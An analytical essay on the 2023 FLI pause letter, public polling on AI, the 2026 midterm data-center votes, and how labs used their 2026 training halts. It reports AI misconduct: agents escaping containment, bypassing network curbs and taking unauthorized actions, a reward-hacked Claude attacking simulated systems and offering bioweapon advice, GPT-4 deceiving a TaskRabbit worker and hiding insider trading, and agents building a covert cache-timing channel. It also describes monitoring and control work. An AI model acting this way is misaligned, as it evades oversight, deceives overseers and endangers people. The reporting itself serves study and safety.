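Public concern about AI can be widespread without being strong. Rethink Priorities asked people in 2023 how much they worried about AI in daily life, and 72 per cent answered a little or not at all. In April of that year, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and AI ranked fifth for concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

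A parent alarmed by a companion chatbot, a truck driver and a safety researcher can all answer "too fast" for different reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who was most afraid of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night and then brought up *The Terminator*.

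An ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll from October 2026 separates some of these fears. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share of Americans who saw a "high risk" of each:

| Risk from the growth of AI | Share calling it high |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% |
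| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of Americans think AI poses a high risk of extinction, but twice as many fear for jobs. In YouGov's June poll, only 22 per cent agreed with a claim, adapted from Yudkowsky but not attributed to him, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, while 50 per cent disagreed. In the same poll, 65 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly. Many Americans therefore reject the most extreme warning but still want AI to advance more slowly.

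CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey, reports that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China, and that very few want to halt AI development completely. People with these views might support a six-month pause at a few companies, or they might withdraw that support if they learned that China was four months behind.

### What voters did in November 2026

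Voters acted on these opinions in the midterm elections, approving limits on data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Ohio banned data center construction, and Maine paused it for 180 days, almost exactly as long as the pause FLI had requested on training runs.

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, cites an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. Lau and colleagues describe the finding as about "AI and data centers" and see a mandate on AI policy in it. That is a broad reading of a question about data centers, and such exit polls let voters name several major factors. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise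 reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. The economy and Trump mattered more, according to CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Wiblin, who would have liked AI to decide the election, ranked it fourth or fifth.

In August, researchers writing in Talking Points Memo asked 1,000 adults what they thought of local data centers and to explain why in their own words. Damage to the environment came up in 28 per cent of the answers, quality of life in 15 per cent, distrust of AI or its makers in 13 per cent and utility bills in 10 per cent. In an earlier Politico poll, cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29 per cent of people worried most about electricity costs, 24 per cent about blackouts and 21 per cent about jobs.

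Some people may oppose data centers because they have no other way to have a say on AI. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), support for banning local data centers fell from 57 to 38 per cent when respondents could choose AI standards instead. AIPI campaigns for such standards, and any attractive third option would have drawn people away from a ban. Still, the 19-point fall suggests that some of the majority had concerns other than water and noise.

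A ban on construction in Ohio would not stop a company from training its next model in another state. If FLI's supporters count these 40 victories as votes for a pause, they are counting people who may never have thought about one.

### Whether the letter moved opinion

Axios wrote in September 2023 that the debate after the letter had "deepened public unease" with AI. The timing fits, since Pew's measure of concern jumped between December 2022 and August 2023. But in those months ChatGPT also reached a mass audience, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the lab chiefs signed the statement on extinction. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* (2023) also found Americans much more concerned in 2023 than in 2021, but ChatGPT arrived between those dates too.

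Two polls asked similar questions shortly before and after the letter. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 41 per cent of Americans expected more harm than good from AI, and 55 per cent favored a federal agency to regulate it the way drugs are regulated. In April Rethink Priorities found 31 per cent and 70 per cent. The fall in expectations of harm may be due to differences in the questions, since Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and Rethink Priorities offered more possible answers. The rise in support for regulation could be an effect of the letter, of ChatGPT or of a different sample. Neither comparison is good enough to attribute a change to the letter, but they don't show people turning against regulation after reading about it.

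The more recent souring on AI is more likely to have come from fear of job losses than from the 2023 letter. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. In Gallup's series, views on AI's harm shifted most among adults under 30, and the share of them expecting job losses rose by 13 points in the same year. CBS News found that pessimism about AI was more closely correlated with fear for jobs than with age or party. This evidence is all correlational, but it comes from three pollsters.

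Wider use of chatbots has not reassured people much. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) finds that use has risen substantially since 2024, but also finds deep skepticism, including among younger adults. In YouGov's second poll in 2023, 63 per cent of frequent users of AI were at least somewhat concerned that it might end humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used it. Vigers and Lall found that users trust AI more than non-users do. Someone who finds a chatbot impressive could both trust AI more and worry more that it might end humanity.

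The incidents of 2026 changed the main poll figures surprisingly little. YouGov's July poll began four days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and the share answering "too quickly" was 2 points lower than in early June. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39 per cent called AI's effect on society negative in September, up from 36 per cent in August, a change within the margin of error. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey, completed on 19 July before the disclosure, in which 68 per cent thought the government had done too little about AI. Wiblin credits the hacks and Coxon's resignation with building support in Congress. He may be right about politicians, but most of the public already thought AI was going too fast.

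By September, 69 per cent of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Slowing down would be good according to 55 per cent and bad according to 13 per cent, though probably few of them were thinking of FLI.

### Do extreme warnings cost a speaker trust?

An experiment, unlike a poll, could show whether people would have trusted FLI more if it had been less alarming. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* came close to testing this in April 2023, with 300 Americans in six groups of 50. Participants answered questions before and after seeing a warning, such as an interview with Stuart Russell on CNN or Gary Marcus on CNBC, and then gave their views on a moratorium. But the questions covered confidence in the media channel, not in the speaker, and groups of 50 are too small to show modest differences between messengers. Hoes and Gilardi's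 experiments on distraction measured worry about AI, not trust in whoever was raising the alarm.

In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that people who strongly believed the world is just became more skeptical of global warming after reading an article about it that ended in catastrophe, and less skeptical if the article ended with possible solutions. FLI's letter both warned of losing control of civilization and proposed a response. Whether readers of AI warnings react the same way is an open question, and a warning may affect belief in the danger differently from trust in the person describing it.

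The claim that the cause lost public support is *not borne out*. Americans were at least as keen to slow AI in 2026 as in 2023, and about half of people in five other rich countries would pause it. The letter's effect on that support is *untested*. YouGov's wording experiment makes it unlikely that the letter did much harm at first, and fear of losing jobs explains the later rise in support better than anything FLI wrote.

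## Whether six months in 2023 could have been put to use

Even a pause that most of the public supported could have been a waste of time. Brookings predicted a "What Next?" problem. As the six months ran out, some people would want to extend the pause, others to lift it, and others to write new rules about which work to forbid. Until they settled the argument, companies would struggle to hire, invest in research or plan products.

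The other complaint, which Astral Codex Ten reported from a debate in September 2023, was that the labs would spend the six months preparing for their next big training run anyway. That fitted OpenAI in spring 2023, but not Google. A pause starting in September would probably have interrupted training at Anthropic too, since it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on many tests, in March 2024.

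In September 2026 Amodei raised the objection again in a new form. He thought slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. He compared studying the alignment of models that could barely act or deceive to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

### When the pause would have ended

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did have an answer to "What Next?", though not a practical one. Its April policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), asked labs to stop until they had protocols that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. No developer of a frontier model has met that standard since. If the labs had taken the condition literally, the six-month pause would not have ended. FLI also admitted that its requests to governments would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". In September 2023 it would therefore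 have had good reason to ask for an extension, and the labs could fairly have complained that they had agreed to six months.

The 2026 halts with a narrow purpose avoided this argument. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's conditions for restarting in September were to close one gap in its network filter and check for others. Engineers can tell when they have done both.

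OpenAI set vaguer conditions for alignment. In August it kept its largest planned run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", without specifying how much. After the September halt it cut its frontier training off from the internet until better safeguards justify reconnecting it, but it did not describe those safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A vague condition can work within one company because its managers decide when it has been met, but FLI's pause would have needed several rival companies, or a government, to agree.

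### What FLI wanted done, and when it happened

The table gives dates for the shared safety protocols that the Future of Life Institute wanted from the pause, and for six of the institute's seven requests to policymakers.

| Request | Kind of work | First step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety protocols | Mostly technical | Voluntary promises by seven companies, July 2023 | Each company still writes its own |
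| Outside audits | Both | Tests of GPT-4 before its release | Evaluators inside two labs by consent; legal duty in Illinois from 2028 |
| Watermarks and provenance | Mostly technical | Promised by the same companies, July 2023 | Labels compulsory in China since September 2025; patchy elsewhere |
| Dedicated regulators | Institutional | EU AI Office, 2024 | The EU can fine developers; no federal regulator in the United States |
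| Tracking of compute | Institutional | Biden's order, October 2023 | Repealed in the United States; developers must notify the EU of the largest models |
| Liability for harm | Institutional | Ordinary lawsuits | No general AI liability law; the EU dropped its draft in 2025 |
| Public money for safety research | Institutional | Britain's AI Safety Institute, late 2023 | The institute continues under a new name |

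The seventh request, for institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, is too broad to date.

The six months after the letter produced only promises. In an October 2023 update, OpenAI listed what it had done since making its voluntary commitments on 21 July. It had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for shared safety standards, with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It was also setting up a team to study catastrophic risks and writing a policy on how to respond to them. These companies had started on the first item of FLI's list within four months of the letter without pausing.

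AI companies have not finished writing shared safety standards. When Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026, he was still hoping that other companies would propose their own approaches and that shared standards would follow, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Rules that a company writes for itself are also easy to change. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). European law has made some of these rules firmer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the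 EU's AI Act and uses the law's compute thresholds, which the company's own rules do not use.

Amodei's argument about bacteria applies mainly to the technical items. Researchers need a model that can deceive before they can write a good test for deception, but a regulator can count chips, hire staff or draft a liability rule regardless of what the models can do.

### What researchers could learn from weak models

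Amodei's own company, Anthropic, made good use of the first half of 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), given to a Senate subcommittee in July, describes a six-month study of whether language models could help someone misuse biology. Working with biosecurity experts, Anthropic found that models could fill in some of the steps missing from textbooks and search engines, but incompletely and unreliably. It expected models to be able to fill in all of them within two or three years if developers added no safeguards. Anthropic then trained its models to refuse more requests for such help and built systems to catch users who made them. Its current models still have safeguards of this kind, which are programs that check inputs and outputs.

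Other work from that year has lasted too. Anthropic trained Claude 2, released that July, with Constitutional AI, a method for teaching a model to follow written principles, and still gives its models a constitution. In October 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published a way to find signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. OpenAI's monitoring now starts with detectors that read internal activity at every token a model produces. In December Redwood Research tested ways to get useful code from GPT-4 while assuming it was trying to sneak in flaws, using the weaker GPT-3.5 to check its work. Developers now routinely use one model to monitor another.

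Amodei also slightly undersells the models of 2023. FLI pointed out at the time that testers had got GPT-4 to trick a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The testers had prompted it to get past the puzzle, so this shows little about what it would do unasked. But in November 2023 Apollo Research put GPT-4 in the role of a stock trader under pressure. The model traded on an inside tip and usually hid the reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to do either.

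Some of the most important research could not have been done in 2023. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on reward hacking, or earning a high score in training without doing the task properly. Researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat, then put it in simulated versions of the summer's hacking incidents. It broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked other companies' simulated systems and was willing to give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. No 2023 model could have carried out such long chains of actions, so nobody could have discovered then that cheating in training leads to this behavior.

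Researchers could use GPT-4 to develop methods for filtering requests, reading internal activity and checking one model with another, all of which would also be relevant to more advanced models. But GPT-4 was not a determined agent trying to beat a test, so they could not use it to study how such an agent behaves.

Belrose, who opposed a pause, made the related argument in 2023 that theorists who wrote about alignment before there were interesting models to study had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan, another participant, replied that some of the early theory had held up. Belrose's point is a good reason not to stop before useful models exist, but under FLI's proposal researchers could still have studied GPT-4, though they would have waited longer for something better.

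### How the labs used the halts of 2026

| Use of the time | OpenAI | Anthropic | Possible in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Stronger isolation of code and networks; an offline copy of the web for training | Tighter test environments; a monitor that blocks attempts to escape | In part, but without strong agents to test it |
| Security of model weights | Fewer standing privileges in research systems | Fewer people and programs with access to the weights | Yes |
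| Alignment | Better detection of unsafe behavior in training | Repair of faulty training environments | Only a little |
| Moving people and resources | New secure systems went to safety research first | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Yes |

Anthropic did much of this before its summer halts. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were building new ones faster than anyone could check them. The checks found problems in over 10 per cent of the environments in use. The 150 engineers also moved that month, and product teams stopped work on most new features. No team could return to its previous work until it met strict security criteria. The pauses after the hacking incidents had a narrower aim. Anthropic wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its tests, according to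 Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Containment took up much of the time at both labs, and strong models helped most with this work. OpenAI set AI agents to attack its own training systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of the few connected services OpenAI had kept for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also found a way to pass messages to each other by changing data in a processor's memory cache and timing how long it took to load. GPT-4 could hardly have done that, and no agent in 2023 needed such strong containment.

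Labs could still have worked on protecting model weights, because a thief can copy a weak model as easily as a strong one. In his 2023 testimony Amodei asked for strict cybersecurity standards for all frontier developers, and FLI's brief that April asked for measures against leaks. A lab that had spent six months of 2023 on this would have had better defenses when its models became worth stealing.

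Extra time isn't necessarily used well, even with the models of 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer halts but told Nolan that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

### An early start on slow work

FLI's best reply to Amodei is that rules take years to write. Its April 2023 brief describes governments as "slow and deliberate" and presents the pause as a chance for them to catch up. Events since then support the first claim, that governments are slow. Biden's order came seven months after the letter, and the EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until more than three years after it. Compulsory audits in Illinois will have taken nearly five years. A government that waited until models were dangerous before it started writing rules would have been years late.

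Amodei argued much the same in 2023. He told the senators to write policy for the technology of two or three years ahead. That period ended in July 2026, the month OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. He also asked for compulsory safety tests during training and before release, and said that although they might slow AI substantially, "this may be a necessary outcome". So he saw a use for extra time in 2023, at least for governments. In June 2026 Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause so that "societal structures" and alignment research could keep up. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes the passage and remarks that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions in revenue.

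But officials could start early without a pause, and some did. A pause would have helped by keeping models weaker while officials worked. If it had set the frontier back by one to four months, as guessed earlier, European regulators would have faced models that much less advanced when they got their powers in August 2026. That would have been a small benefit after a wait of 40 months. FLI also hoped that a pause would create political will. It might have, or it might have made the problem look less urgent. An early start can also be undone, as it was when Trump repealed Biden's reporting rule after less than 15 months.

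Astral Codex Ten's report includes an argument that a pause would have done harm because chips would keep improving and progress would jump when training resumed. At the growth rates Amodei gave the Senate, raw computing power would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 to 3.2 in six months, which is small compared with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The claim that nobody would have agreed on how to end the pause is *untested*, though a dispute was likely because FLI's condition was impossible to meet. Gasser's claim that six months was too short to put the rules into effect is *borne out*, and FLI conceded this within days of publishing the letter. The claim that the labs had no large run to interrupt is *partly borne out*, because Google had one but OpenAI did not.

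Amodei's judgment is also *partly borne out*. Much of what the labs did with their time in 2026 needed models that did not exist in 2023, but better security, tests for misuse and the first work on regulation did not need them. Whether a pause would have sped up any of this work is *untested*. It would probably have helped only a little, because researchers and officials did much of the work in 2023 while the labs kept training.
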